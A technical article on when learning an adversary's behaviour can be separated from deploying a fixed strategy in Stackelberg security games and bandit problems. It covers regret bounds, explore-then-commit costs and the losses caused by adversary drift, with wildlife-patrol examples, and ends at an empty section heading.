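# Learning and Deployment Against a Changing Adversary: When the Two Phases Can Be Separated

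## Learning an adversary, then fixing a strategy

Learn-then-deploy is a two-phase method for playing against an adversary whose aims and habits the player does not initially know. The player first estimates the adversary's aims and habits from data, then computes the best strategy against that estimate and follows it without updates for the rest of the game. The method belongs to game theory and to online learning, the study of making repeated decisions while receiving feedback. It assumes that the adversary's aims and habits during deployment are the same as when the player studied them.

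A planner of ranger patrols in a wildlife park might spend a season sending patrols across the park, recording where they find snares and fitting a model of where poachers go. She would then pick the schedule that scores best under the model, and the rangers would follow it for the next year. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes patrol planning of this kind, with a model of poacher behaviour learned from past data. Theorists have often assumed the same separation between learning and deployment. In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) describe earlier work in which learning converges on a nearly optimal strategy, "which is then played until the end of time". They explain that this works because the defender in those papers faces exactly the same situation in every round.

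In the multi-armed bandit problem, a simplified version of this situation, a player repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown average reward, and sees only the reward of the option she picked. Learn-then-deploy is called explore-then-commit in this setting. The player tries every option a number of times, then sticks with the one that looks best. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2017) points out that if the environment doesn't change, a player can eventually be confident which option is best. Under drift, meaning any change in the adversary over time, she always needs to keep exploring.

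### The game and the feedback

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes the commitment and then acts. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions, such as patrolling the river on 60% of days and the hills on the rest. The follower's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given that commitment. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with too few resources to cover every target, and the follower is an attacker choosing where to strike. When Balcan and colleagues wrote, the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles airport police were using algorithms that solve such games.

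To solve such a game, the defender needs the adversary parameters, which determine how the attacker behaves. In the simplest models, these are his payoffs. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the number of targets he attacks in a round. Other models don't assume the attacker is perfectly rational. In the quantal response model, surveyed in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018), he favours better targets but doesn't always choose the best one. A parameter λ sets how strongly he favours them, and as λ grows, his behaviour approaches the best response.

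When the game repeats over T rounds, the defender can infer these parameters from what the attacker does. With full-information feedback, she learns after each round which type of attacker she faced, and hence his parameters, so she can work out how he would have responded to any strategy, including ones she has never played. With bandit feedback, she sees only which target he struck, so she learns little beyond how he responds to the strategy she used. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) uses the names type feedback and action feedback for much the same distinction.

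### A game with two targets

*Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) introduces the subject with a game of two targets and one patrol. The version here uses specific numbers to illustrate the definitions. The defender covers target 1 with probability p and target 2 with probability 1 − p. If the attacker chooses an uncovered target, the defender loses 10 at target 1 or 1 at target 2, and the attacker gains a at target 1 or 1 at target 2. If the target is covered, the defender loses nothing and the attacker gains nothing.

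Target 1 is uncovered with probability 1 − p, so attacking it gives the attacker an expected payoff of a(1 − p). Target 2 is uncovered with probability p, so attacking it gives an expected payoff of p. The attacker chooses target 1 when a(1 − p) > p, or equivalently when p < a/(1 + a). When a = 1, this threshold is 1/2.

| Coverage of target 1 (p) | Attacker expects at target 1 | Attacker expects at target 2 | He strikes | Defender's expected loss |
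|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | target 1 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | target 1 | 6 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | target 1 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | target 2 (tie) | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | target 2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | target 2 | 1 |

When p is below 0.5, the defender's expected loss is 10(1 − p), which is always more than 5. When p is 0.5 or higher, her expected loss is p. Her best choice is therefore p = 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.5.

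That answer depends on how ties are broken. At p = 0.5 the attacker is indifferent, and in the table the tie is broken in the defender's favour, as it is in Chen and colleagues' model. Without this convention, she can come as close to 0.5 as she likes by covering target 1 slightly more than half the time, but no strategy attains it. Either way, coverage one percentage point below the best level multiplies the loss by ten, and a small drift in a could do the same.

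### Static, dynamic and policy regret

Regret is the gap between what a player lost and what some benchmark would have lost. Write xₜ for the strategy in round t and ℓₜ(x) for the expected loss that strategy x would bring in that round, once the attacker has best-responded to it. Static regret uses the best single fixed strategy in hindsight as the benchmark:

Static regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ ℓₜ(x)

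This formula can be misleading in a Stackelberg game. Suppose the defender plays p = 0.5 and the attacker strikes target 2 in every round. Against those attacks, p = 0 looks perfect because it always covers target 2. But if she had played p = 0, the attacker would have struck target 1 instead, and she would have lost 10 per round. Balcan and colleagues avoid this error by evaluating each strategy against the sequence of attackers who arrived, letting each attacker choose a target in response to that strategy.

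Dynamic regret lets the benchmark change its strategy every round:

Dynamic regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σₜ minₓ ℓₜ(x)

Dynamic regret is never smaller than static regret, as *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) notes, and it can be far larger under drift. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) gives an example in which the best fixed action is suboptimal in every round. The same is true in a simpler game of T rounds, where the player chooses a number and loses its squared distance from a mark that sits at 0 for the first half of the game and at 1 for the second. The best fixed choice is 1/2, which loses 1/4 in every round, so a player who makes it has zero static regret but a dynamic regret of T/4. Static regret is thus a lenient standard for anyone who learns and then deploys, because its benchmark is also a strategy that never changes.

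Both formulas take the sequence of attackers as given. If earlier play shapes later attacks, the loss in round t depends on the whole history, ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), and the benchmark has to include the history that a different strategy would have produced. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret for this purpose:

Policy regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ ℓₜ(x, …, x)

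Their argument for policy regret starts with a way to keep ordinary regret low despite heavy losses. Suppose one action provokes the adversary into assigning every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A player who repeats it loses 1 in almost every round, yet her ordinary regret stays bounded, because each alternative would also have lost 1 against an adversary already provoked. If some other fixed action would have kept the adversary calm and the losses near zero, her policy regret grows by almost 1 per round.

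The comparison is easiest to interpret when the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. His response to a fixed strategy then settles once the player has used it for m rounds, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses that settled response to define the benchmark. Minimising ordinary regret does not guarantee low policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that against some adversaries, sequences of play that keep either kind of regret growing more slowly than T let the other grow in proportion to T.

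### How the adversary comes to differ from the estimate

Some drift would happen whatever the defender did. Chen and colleagues mention poachers whose operations grow and shrink with the seasons, and network intruders who can strike more servers as they accumulate compromised machines. Such change can be smooth or abrupt, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses this distinction to classify learning algorithms. Theorists commonly limit the change with a variation budget, a bound V on the total movement of the parameters over the T rounds. In the two-target game, a rise in a from 1 to 1.5 and a return to 1 would use up a budget of 1. Another approach counts the intervals within which nothing changes, which suits a few sudden jumps better than long, gradual change.

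The attacker may also adapt to the defender's strategy from one round to the next, not just within a round. For example, he may avoid places where patrols were heavy last month, or return to places where he wasn't caught. The estimate may therefore be accurate for the patrols that generated the data but wrong for those the planner introduces next. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier behaviour models for assuming that enough data from the initial rounds would give a reliable model, and for ignoring how attackers adapt to their own successes and failures.

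Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, looked for a response of this kind in patrol records from two Ugandan parks between 2010 and 2016. They divided the parks into one-kilometre squares and modelled the chance of detecting illegal activity in each square from its underlying attractiveness to poachers, current patrol effort and past patrol effort. Current effort has to be in the model because rangers who walk further find more snares. The coefficient on past effort was negative in every version, between −0.042 and −0.306 per standard deviation, so each standard deviation of past effort was associated with 4% to 26% lower odds of detection. Past detections in neighbouring squares raised the odds, which Xu and colleagues interpreted as poachers moving to adjacent squares. The evidence for deterrence looks firmer than the evidence for displacement, because a wave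 of poaching passing through a district would also make detections in one square predict detections in the next. The tables give no standard errors for either effect.

Deception is the remaining source of change, and it corrupts the data as the leader collects it. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a follower who cares about future rounds and may choose an inferior action now to mislead the leader's learning algorithm. In the two-target game, an attacker could leave target 1 alone while the defender is studying him, hoping to find it thinly covered later. His behavior can change between the phases even if his payoffs stay the same, because his incentive to hide them changes.

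### Stopping the learning and splitting the design

In learn-then-deploy, the learner learns first and acts afterwards. Learning can also continue after a dedicated exploration phase. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) replaces the commit phase with an algorithm that keeps adapting, so that the leader can cope with a wider range of followers who are themselves still learning.

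Separation can also mean designing a system in two independent pieces, even if the planner never stops learning. She tunes an estimator for accuracy, and a decision rule treats the latest estimate as the truth. Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, call this approach predict-then-optimize and prove that it can go wrong in games. A less accurate prediction sometimes yields a better payoff, and in some games even the exact truth is not the best input for the decision rule.

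In the two-target game, a more accurate estimate can lead to a larger loss. When the true value of a is 1, a defender who estimates 0.9 covers target 1 with probability 0.474, just below the boundary, and loses 5.26 a round. A defender who estimates 1.2 covers it with probability 0.545 and loses 0.545. The second defender's error is twice as large, but her loss is about a tenth as great, because overestimating a keeps her coverage above the boundary. Tuning an estimator for accuracy alone would favour the estimate of 0.9, despite the larger loss.

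Boundaries like this one are common. For a class of games with N actions on each side, Handina and colleagues show that, as N grows, at least about half of all leader strategies lie within 1/(2N) of a point where the follower's response changes. Their theorem does not establish how much the leader loses by crossing such a boundary. Running the estimator for longer does not fix the mismatch, because the designer gave it the wrong objective. In certain control problems, a separation principle allows the estimator and controller to be designed independently without loss of performance, but it does not justify stopping learning.

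### Practical reasons to stop

Exploration can cause large losses. To find out whether the boundary lies below one half, the defender in the two-target game has to try a value such as p = 0.4. If a is 1, she loses 6 in that single round, as much as she would lose in twelve rounds of the best strategy. Confining such experiments to a short initial phase limits the total loss from them.

Sometimes the experiment is not worth running. In another example from Blum and colleagues, the defender loses L if target 1 is attacked while uncovered, and there are two equally likely types of attacker, one who values that target at 2 and one who values it at 1. Covering target 1 three-fifths of the time for one round would reveal the attacker's type. But if L is much larger than the number of rounds, the defender does better to cover it two-thirds of the time in every round, which keeps both types away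 from it.

Testing can be worthwhile in a longer game. With L = 10, ties broken in the defender's favour and expected losses added up, the cautious strategy loses 2/3 a round. The test loses 4 against one type and 0.6 against the other, or 2.3 on average. Afterwards the defender can play the best fixed strategy for the type she found, which loses an average of 1/12 less a round than the cautious strategy. One round of learning followed by a fixed strategy therefore has a lower total expected loss than the cautious strategy if the game lasts at least 21 rounds.

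Full-information feedback removes this reason for separating the phases. The defender would learn the attacker's type after the first round even if she had played the cautious strategy, and could then compute the loss of every alternative without trying it. She would have no experiments to confine to a separate phase, and would get new information from each further round of ordinary play.

Few defenders get full information. *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (2025) calls bandit feedback the more realistic setting, although its algorithm's regret there grows at close to the full-information rate. In the Ugandan records, rangers rarely saw the attacker. Of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth National Park, 2,063 were of poaching activity and 111 were direct sightings of poachers.

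There are other reasons to fix a strategy, even when collecting information takes no resources. A park authority can test a fixed schedule in simulation, try it in one district and have a senior officer approve it before rangers follow that same schedule. If the strategy keeps updating, the officer has to approve a rule for producing schedules without having seen all the schedules it will produce.

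Updates also cost money, because someone has to redraw routes, brief patrols and move equipment. Bandit theorists represent this as a switching cost, a charge for every change of action. *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (2019) treats it alongside policy regret. Arora and colleagues connect the two by observing that a switching cost is equivalent to an adversary who remembers one round, since the loss depends on the present action and the one before it. If a new schedule would cost the park more than the poaching it would prevent, the planner should keep the old one, even if her latest data are good.

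## The cost of separation when the adversary stays the same

A player who learns first and then deploys loses payoff in two ways, even if the adversary never changes. During learning, she plays strategies to gain information, and some of them are poor. During deployment, she plays a strategy computed from an imperfect estimate. A longer learning phase increases the first loss and reduces the second.

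### How long to learn

Suppose that every strategy's payoff in a round is within 1 of the best strategy's, so the player loses at most n over n learning rounds compared with playing the best strategy. Suppose also that after these rounds her estimate of the adversary parameters is off by at most c/√n, where the constant c depends on how noisy her observations are. The error in an average of independent observations typically shrinks at this rate, so four times as much data halves it. Finally, suppose that a change in the parameters alters any strategy's payoff by at most L times the size of the change.

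Under these assumptions, she misjudges the payoff of any strategy by at most Lc/√n. She may overrate the strategy she picks by that much and underrate the best strategy by as much again, so her pick falls short by at most 2Lc/√n a round. The deployment phase lasts at most T rounds, which gives

Total cost ≤ n + 2LcT/√n

The right-hand side is smallest when its derivative, 1 − LcT/n^(3/2), is zero, so the best length for the learning phase is n = (LcT)^(2/3). The learning phase then contributes at most (LcT)^(2/3) to the total, and deployment contributes at most twice that, so the total is at most 3(LcT)^(2/3).

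If Lc = 1, the player should use 100 rounds of a 1,000-round game for learning, and she loses at most 300 in total. In a game of a million rounds, she should use 10,000 for learning, and she loses at most 30,000. The bound on her average loss per round falls from 0.3 to 0.03 and keeps falling as the game gets longer. Drift would add a third term to the bound, which grows with the time she holds the strategy.

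The assumption about L fails at the boundary in the two-target game, where a slight underestimate of a multiplies the defender's loss by ten. If she knows her estimate is within ε of the truth, she can avoid this by choosing the coverage that would be right for her estimate plus ε. For values of a near 1, this keeps the attacker at target 2, and her loss per round is at most 2ε more than under the best strategy, so her extra loss is again proportional to her error.

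### Data from enough strategies

The error of c/√n also depends on which strategies the player used while learning. In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015) study a defender who learns the probability that an attacker strikes each target under each possible pattern of coverage. She fits this response function to records of past patrols and attacks, then optimises her strategy against it. They wanted to explain why, in earlier experiments, models that predicted attacks accurately had led to defender strategies that performed badly.

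Suppose the defender in the two-target game covers target 1 with probability 0.6 in every learning round. The attacker strikes target 2 each time, so a model in which he always strikes target 2 fits the data perfectly. Under that model, her best strategy is to cover target 2 all the time. If she does, he switches to target 1 and she loses 10 a round. Another thousand learning rounds at 0.6 would make her more confident in the model without correcting it.

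Sinha and colleagues prove a limit on how far the defender's payoff can fall below the best possible. The proof requires accurate predictions, an attacker whose response changes smoothly with coverage, and data that include enough strategies close to both the one that looks best under the learned model and the one that really is best. Since the defender doesn't know the latter in advance, she has to try strategies from every part of the space that she can't already dismiss as inferior. A few attacks against each of many strategies are therefore more useful than many attacks against a few. Even with such data, the guaranteed payoff improves slowly as predictions improve. Part of the limit depends on the cube root of the prediction error, so if the model can represent the attacker exactly, an eightfold reduction in that error only halves that part.

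Measurements by Sinha and colleagues give some support to the c/√n rate. They used 655 poaching attacks recorded in Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2012 and repeatedly split the data into a part for fitting and a part for testing. For a model related to quantal response, 99 of 100 splits had an error below 2.81 with a quarter of the data and below 1.8 with all of it. They report a close fit to the inverse square root of the sample size, but this threshold fell by 36%, whereas an error proportional to 1/√n would have fallen by half. Both parts of each split came from the same year of patrols, so the test measures prediction under familiar patrol strategies and doesn't show how poachers would respond to a very different schedule.

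A second dataset, from online participants playing the attacker, comes closer to that. It covers 16 defender strategies, with about 40 attacks against each. The researchers fitted their models to 11 strategies and tested them on the other five. A flexible model that assumed only smooth responses had predicted the Ugandan attacks best, but here it did worse than the simpler model. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and to participants who may have behaved more simply than poachers. Eleven strategies also leave wide gaps between the observed responses, which the simpler model fills using a formula.

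### Learning a commitment from best responses

If an attacker always best-responds, the defender can learn much faster than the 1/√n rate, because the attacker's responses contain no noise. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) studies how a leader, here the defender, can learn her best commitment without knowing the follower's payoffs. Methods for computing that commitment had assumed that she knew them. The paper's results are mostly positive.

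In the two-target game, the defender needs to find the boundary, which is the lowest coverage of target 1 at which the attacker prefers target 2. She can start by covering target 1 half the time. If he strikes target 2, the boundary is at 0.5 or below, and she tries 0.25 next. If he strikes target 1, the boundary is above 0.5, and she tries 0.75. Each test halves the interval that can contain the boundary, so ten tests narrow it to less than 0.001. She then commits to the upper end of the interval, and her loss per round is less than 0.001 above that of the best strategy.

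She loses a lot during the tests themselves. When a is 1, the first test lands on the boundary, but she can't know that. Her next nine tests all fall below it, and she loses between 5 and 7.5 on each. Over the ten tests, she loses about 45 more than she would in ten rounds of the best strategy. Still, doubling the length of the game adds only about one test, so the loss from learning grows with log T, far more slowly than T^(2/3). The calculation assumes that the attacker responds truthfully and doesn't sacrifice a round to mislead her.

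With more targets, the boundaries become lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents. They divide the leader's strategies into best-response regions, and the follower chooses the same action throughout each region. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the leader's expected payoff is a linear function of her strategy within a region. Once she has located the boundaries, she can therefore compute her commitment by using linear programming to find the best point in each region and then comparing the results.

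The number of tests depends on the structure of the game. For security games, *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) reduced it to a polynomial in the size of the game's description. The defender starts with no information about the attacker and learns his priorities from his responses to randomised deployments. General Stackelberg games can be much harder. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* cites *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) for the result that worst-case regret must grow exponentially with the leader's number of actions, even against a single type of follower.

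Responses become noisy again when different types of follower arrive at random, because each response depends on the follower's type. Personnat and colleagues assume that the leader knows the payoffs of every type but not how common each type is. She can then achieve regret proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, even if she sees only the followers' actions. Her algorithm treats each best-response region as one option in a bandit problem. The guarantee worsens as the number of regions grows, and that number can be very large.

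*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) removes the assumption that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. If she sees only the follower's actions, and a follower payoff takes B bits to write down, there are games in which any algorithm has regret at least on the order of 2^(2B). For 32-bit numbers that is 2^64, or about 18 quintillion. In these games the leader earns something only inside one small region of her strategy space. What she observes outside that region doesn't depend on where it is, so she can do little but search one place after another.

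A park authority is unlikely to face a game built to be that uninformative. But the result shows that a long learning phase does not guarantee a good commitment, and that a list of plausible attackers and their payoffs can help more than extra rounds. The difficulty also disappears if the authority sees the attacker's type after each round. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* gives an algorithm for that case with regret of about √T. The algorithm has no single point at which learning ends. It repeatedly estimates how common the types are, learns the regions for those common enough to matter, discards clearly inferior commitments, and starts again with half the target error.

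### What the learner gives up by committing

A leader who sees the types can also re-optimise after every round, always playing the strategy that would have done best against the types seen so far. Personnat and colleagues show that this rule's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and prove that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly in T.

Under the assumptions behind the T^(2/3) bound, the player can guarantee a smaller loss by updating her estimate throughout the game. If the estimate after t rounds is off by at most c/√t and she always acts on the latest one, she loses at most 2Lc/√t in the next round, which adds up to at most about 4Lc√T over the game. With Lc = 1 and a million rounds, that is 4,000, compared with 30,000 for learning first and deploying afterwards. The comparison requires data to arrive at the same rate whatever she plays, as they do with full-information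 feedback.

Under these conditions, stopping updates late does little harm. The bound rises by 6% if she updates for the first half of the game and then fixes her strategy, and by 74% if she stops updating after a tenth of the game.

Bandit feedback makes the comparison less obvious, because a player who keeps learning must also keep giving up some reward to explore. In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) calculated exactly how much reward a player loses by committing in a simple case. Suppose a company has two website layouts, and each use of a layout brings a reward drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The average rewards differ by a gap Δ, and the company doesn't know which layout is better. Garivier and colleagues compare three kinds of strategy. A fixed design tries each layout a preset number of times and then commits to one. Explore-then-commit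 with a stopping rule alternates between the layouts until the data show clearly enough which is better, and then commits. A fully sequential strategy may switch layouts at any time.

As T grows, the lowest achievable regret approaches a coefficient times (log T)/Δ, where log is the natural logarithm. The coefficients are as follows.

| | Fixed design | Explore-then-commit with a stopping rule | Fully sequential |
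|---|---|---|---|
| Gap unknown | no logarithmic guarantee | 4 | 2 |
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |

If the gap is 1/5 but the learner doesn't know it, the formula gives a regret over 10,000 rounds of about 184 for explore-then-commit and 92 for fully sequential play. Using the worse layout throughout would give a regret of 2,000.

The factor of two comes from the evidence the company needs before it can abandon the worse layout. Suppose layout 1 is better by Δ. The company has to rule out the possibility that layout 2 is really better despite the data. If that possibility requires a layout's true average to differ by d from its observed average, m observations of that layout contribute md²/2 units of evidence against the possibility. The loss from a wrong permanent choice is proportional to T, so the company can tolerate an error probability of only about 1/T, which takes about log T units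 of evidence.

A fully sequential strategy uses layout 1 most of the time, so the company learns that layout's average almost exactly. Layout 2 could then be better only if the company had underestimated its average by the whole gap Δ. After m trials of layout 2, the evidence against such an error is mΔ²/2. The company needs this to reach log T, which takes 2 log T/Δ² trials. Each trial adds Δ to the regret, for a total of 2 log T/Δ.

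Under explore-then-commit, the company has tried both layouts equally often when it has to decide. It could have overestimated layout 1 by Δ/2 and underestimated layout 2 by Δ/2, which is more likely than a single error of Δ. As a result, m trials of each layout provide only mΔ²/4 of evidence, and the company needs 4 log T/Δ² trials of the worse layout, twice as many as before. After committing, it keeps collecting data on the chosen layout but can't act on them, even if the results are disappointing.

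Knowing the gap lowers both coefficients, because layout 2, if it is better, must then be better by exactly Δ. For layout 2 to be better, the errors in the two averages would have to add up to 2Δ instead of just over Δ, and ruling out errors twice as large takes a quarter as many observations. The stopping rule needs about a quarter as many observations on average as the fixed design, because it can end the trial early when the data are clear, while the fixed design has to run long enough for unlucky data. If the gap is unknown, no length fixed in advance works well, because a trial long enough for a small gap is wasteful when the gap is large.

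A stopping rule also improves the worst case. Garivier and colleagues give an explore-then-commit strategy whose regret is at most 32√T + 2Δ for any gap Δ. With two options, a player can therefore commit permanently and still match the √T rate. The T^(2/3) bound results from choosing the length of the learning phase before seeing any data.

Much of the remaining loss comes from committing only once. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) lets the player reconsider once. She tries both options, uses the better-looking one for a while, then retests the other before making her final choice. By the retest she has a precise measurement of the option she has been using, so only the other is still uncertain, and the coefficients fall to 2 and 1/2, the same as for fully sequential play. The first trial can be short because little depends on it. In the version for a known gap,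 with a gap of 1 and a million rounds, she starts the retest once she has used her provisional choice about 380 times. For a park authority, this would mean trialling two patrol schedules, adopting one and scheduling one later test of the other.

These coefficients describe very long games. In simulations with a gap of 1/5, Garivier and colleagues found that explore-then-commit with an unknown gap did very well over short horizons. It fell behind only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, or well beyond 250 rounds for this gap. A planner who changes patrols once a month would need more than twenty years to reach 250 rounds. The relative penalty can also shrink with more options. If one option is best and the other K − 1 are equally inferior, committing multiplies the long-run regret by at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1), or about 1.33 for ten options. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that the penalty stays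 close to a factor of two when two options are far better than the rest.

In some problems, commitment doesn't worsen the growth rate of regret. In *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies*, Chen and Al Kontar (2025) consider a manufacturer who checks bolts with a series of costly tests and wants to learn which tests she can skip. When she skips some, she never learns the true value of accepting or rejecting the bolt, so a policy that skips tests doesn't produce the data needed to evaluate it. Chen and Al Kontar prove that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least the order of T^(2/3), and that explore-then-commit achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. In a variant where the reward doesn't depend on the missing results, a different algorithm lowers the rate to about √T.

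A defender is in the manufacturer's position if her preferred patrols tell her nothing about the alternatives. If ordinary patrols do keep producing useful data, she loses more by fixing her strategy after a learning phase than by continuing to learn. Against an unchanging attacker, however, the extra loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

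## What a fixed strategy loses as the adversary drifts

When the adversary drifts, a longer game no longer favours learn-then-deploy. The player's estimate describes his behaviour during the learning phase, and he may move further from it in every round she keeps the same strategy.

### Drift in the loss bound

The bound for an unchanging adversary was n + 2LcT/√n, where c/√n limits the estimation error and L limits how strongly payoffs depend on the adversary parameters. Here the parameters also move by at most v per round, but the player averages her observations over the learning phase as if they were fixed. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this approach "ignore", the simplest of their five ways of handling a changing opponent, and note that a player using it treats real change like random fluctuation.

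Her average describes the parameters as they were, on average, during the learning phase. By round t they have moved at most v(t − 1) from any earlier value, so her estimate is off by at most c/√n + v(t − 1). As before, her strategy falls short by at most 2L times this error. Adding v(t − 1) over all T rounds gives at most vT²/2, so

Total cost ≤ n + 2LcT/√n + LvT²

This total is dynamic regret because it compares her with the best strategy for each round. The drift term doesn't contain n, so the learning phase that minimises the bound still lasts (LcT)^(2/3) rounds, and the first two terms still add up to 3(LcT)^(2/3). A longer learning phase would give her more recent data, but this barely helps, because a more exact sum only replaces T² with T(T − n), which is nearly the same when learning takes up a small part of the game.

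With V = vT for the total drift, the last term is LVT. It stays below the stationary cost of 3(LcT)^(2/3) only if

V ≤ 3(c²/L)^(1/3) × T^(−1/3)

The total drift she can tolerate therefore shrinks as the game gets longer. With L = c = 1, a game of 1,000 rounds has a stationary bound of 300, and a total drift of 0.3 doubles it. In a game of a million rounds, a total drift of 0.03 doubles the bound. The drift per round that doubles the bound falls from 0.0003 in the shorter game to 0.00000003 in the longer one, a factor of 10,000.

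If the defender only wants her average loss per round to approach zero, V can shrink more slowly than T^(−1/3), but it still has to shrink as T grows. An adversary has no reason to drift more slowly just because the defender plans to play longer. If v stays at 0.0001 and L = 1, the drift term alone reaches T after 10,000 rounds. From then on, the bound is no better than what she could guarantee by choosing strategies at random.

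*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* proves a bound with a similar term for a learner who competes with the best fixed action over the whole game. Her dynamic regret is at most her static regret plus 2T times the variation budget, which in that paper is the sum over rounds of the largest change in any action's cost from one round to the next. In the notation above, the extra term is 2LVT. This is twice the term for steady drift because a budget allows all the movement to come at the start, whereas steady drift reaches its full distance only at the end.

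Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, derives a limit of the same form for observations without noise, where there is no estimation error but the drift term remains. If a player tries each option once and no option's reward can move by more than B in total, any option that looked within 2B of the best falls at most 4B short of the best option in any later round. By the same reasoning, the option that looked best falls at most 2B short, so committing to it after the trials loses at most 2BT in total.

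### A game in which the loss is unavoidable

An upper bound can overstate the loss, so supporting the T^(−1/3) condition requires a game in which the loss occurs. In each round of one such game, a player names a number and loses an amount equal to its distance from a mark. The mark moves steadily from 0 to V over T rounds. A player who learned the mark's position at the start and keeps naming 0 loses VT/2 in total. Even the best fixed number, V/2, gives a total loss of VT/4.

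A player who has to name one number throughout loses at least VT/4, whatever learning method she uses. With V = 0.4, she loses at least 0.1 a round on average, however long the game lasts, so constant total drift forces a loss proportional to T. If V shrinks more slowly than T^(−1/3), then VT/4 grows faster than T^(2/3), so the condition is a real limit in this game.

Constant total drift is much less harmful to a player who can relearn. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* proves that every learner's loss must grow in proportion to T when the variation budget does. With a constant budget, a learner who restarts at suitable intervals can bring her average loss towards zero.

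The player loses much less from small errors if her loss is the squared distance instead. If she names 0 throughout, she then loses about V²T/3. For V = 0.1 this is T/300, compared with T/20 when she loses the distance itself. Learning also adds less to her loss. With an estimate whose average squared error is c²/n, her loss against a stationary adversary is n + c²T/n, which has a minimum of 2c√T at n = c√T. The drift loss stays within that order if V is at most of order T^(−1/4). For a million rounds, this is about 0.032, compared with 0.01 for the T^(−1/3) that applies when she loses the distance itself. A defender whose payoff is flat around her best strategy can thus keep it fixed for longer, although her loss from constant drift is still proportional to T.

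### When the change happens

The same total change can cause a fixed strategy almost no loss or a large one, depending on when it happens. The distance game again serves as the example, with 1,000 rounds, 100 of them for learning, and a mark that moves by 0.3 in total. To isolate the effect of drift, we assume the player observes the mark without noise and names its average position over the learning phase.

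| When the mark moves | Her error at the end of the game | Loss during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, after round 25 | 0.075 | 67.5 |
| All at once, after round 100 | 0.3 | 270 |
| All at once, after round 500 | 0.3 | 150 |
| All at once, after round 900 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Steadily, over the whole game | 0.285 | 135 |

A change does the most damage immediately after learning ends, when she has no data from the new regime and the whole deployment phase still to play. A change early in the learning phase does less damage because most of her data come from after it. A change near the end of the game also does less damage because few rounds remain. A single change of size D after round s adds at most 2LD(T − s) to the bound if s falls in the deployment phase.

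*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) plots two reward patterns with the same variation budget, one spread over the whole game and one compressed into its first third. The paper's worst-case guarantee depends on the size of the budget and covers both patterns. A fixed strategy loses more when the change comes early. If the mark in the distance game drifts steadily to V during the first third and then stays there, a player who keeps naming 0 loses 5VT/6, compared with VT/2 when the drift lasts the whole game.

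Poaching that rises and falls with the seasons uses up more of a variation budget every year but may never move far from its average. If the parameters always stay within D of their learning-phase average, a fixed strategy loses at most 2LD per round to drift, however many cycles pass. The planner gets this benefit only if she learns over a whole cycle. If she studies poachers only in the dry season, her estimate may be wrong by the full seasonal swing for part of every year.

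Some changes are necessarily abrupt. In Chen and colleagues' model, for example, attack capacity can only change by whole targets. If the attacker in the two-target game becomes able to strike both targets at once, the defender's expected loss per round is 10(1 − p) + p, where p is her coverage of target 1. Her best p rises from 0.5 to 1, which gives an expected loss of 1. If she keeps p = 0.5, her expected loss is 5.5.

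The player may also lose without any fall in her own payoff, because, as Zhang points out, an option she neglects can become the best one while the reward from her chosen option stays the same. A learner with no guarantee that the environment is stationary "cannot simply commit after initial observations". Zhang calculates the trade-off for a player who knows that one option might improve and knows the size of the payoff gap, g. If she accepts a loss from checking of at most g times the number of other options in a game where nothing changes, then one hidden improvement can make her lose an amount of order gT in a long enough game of T rounds.

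### Small drift and a sudden switch of target

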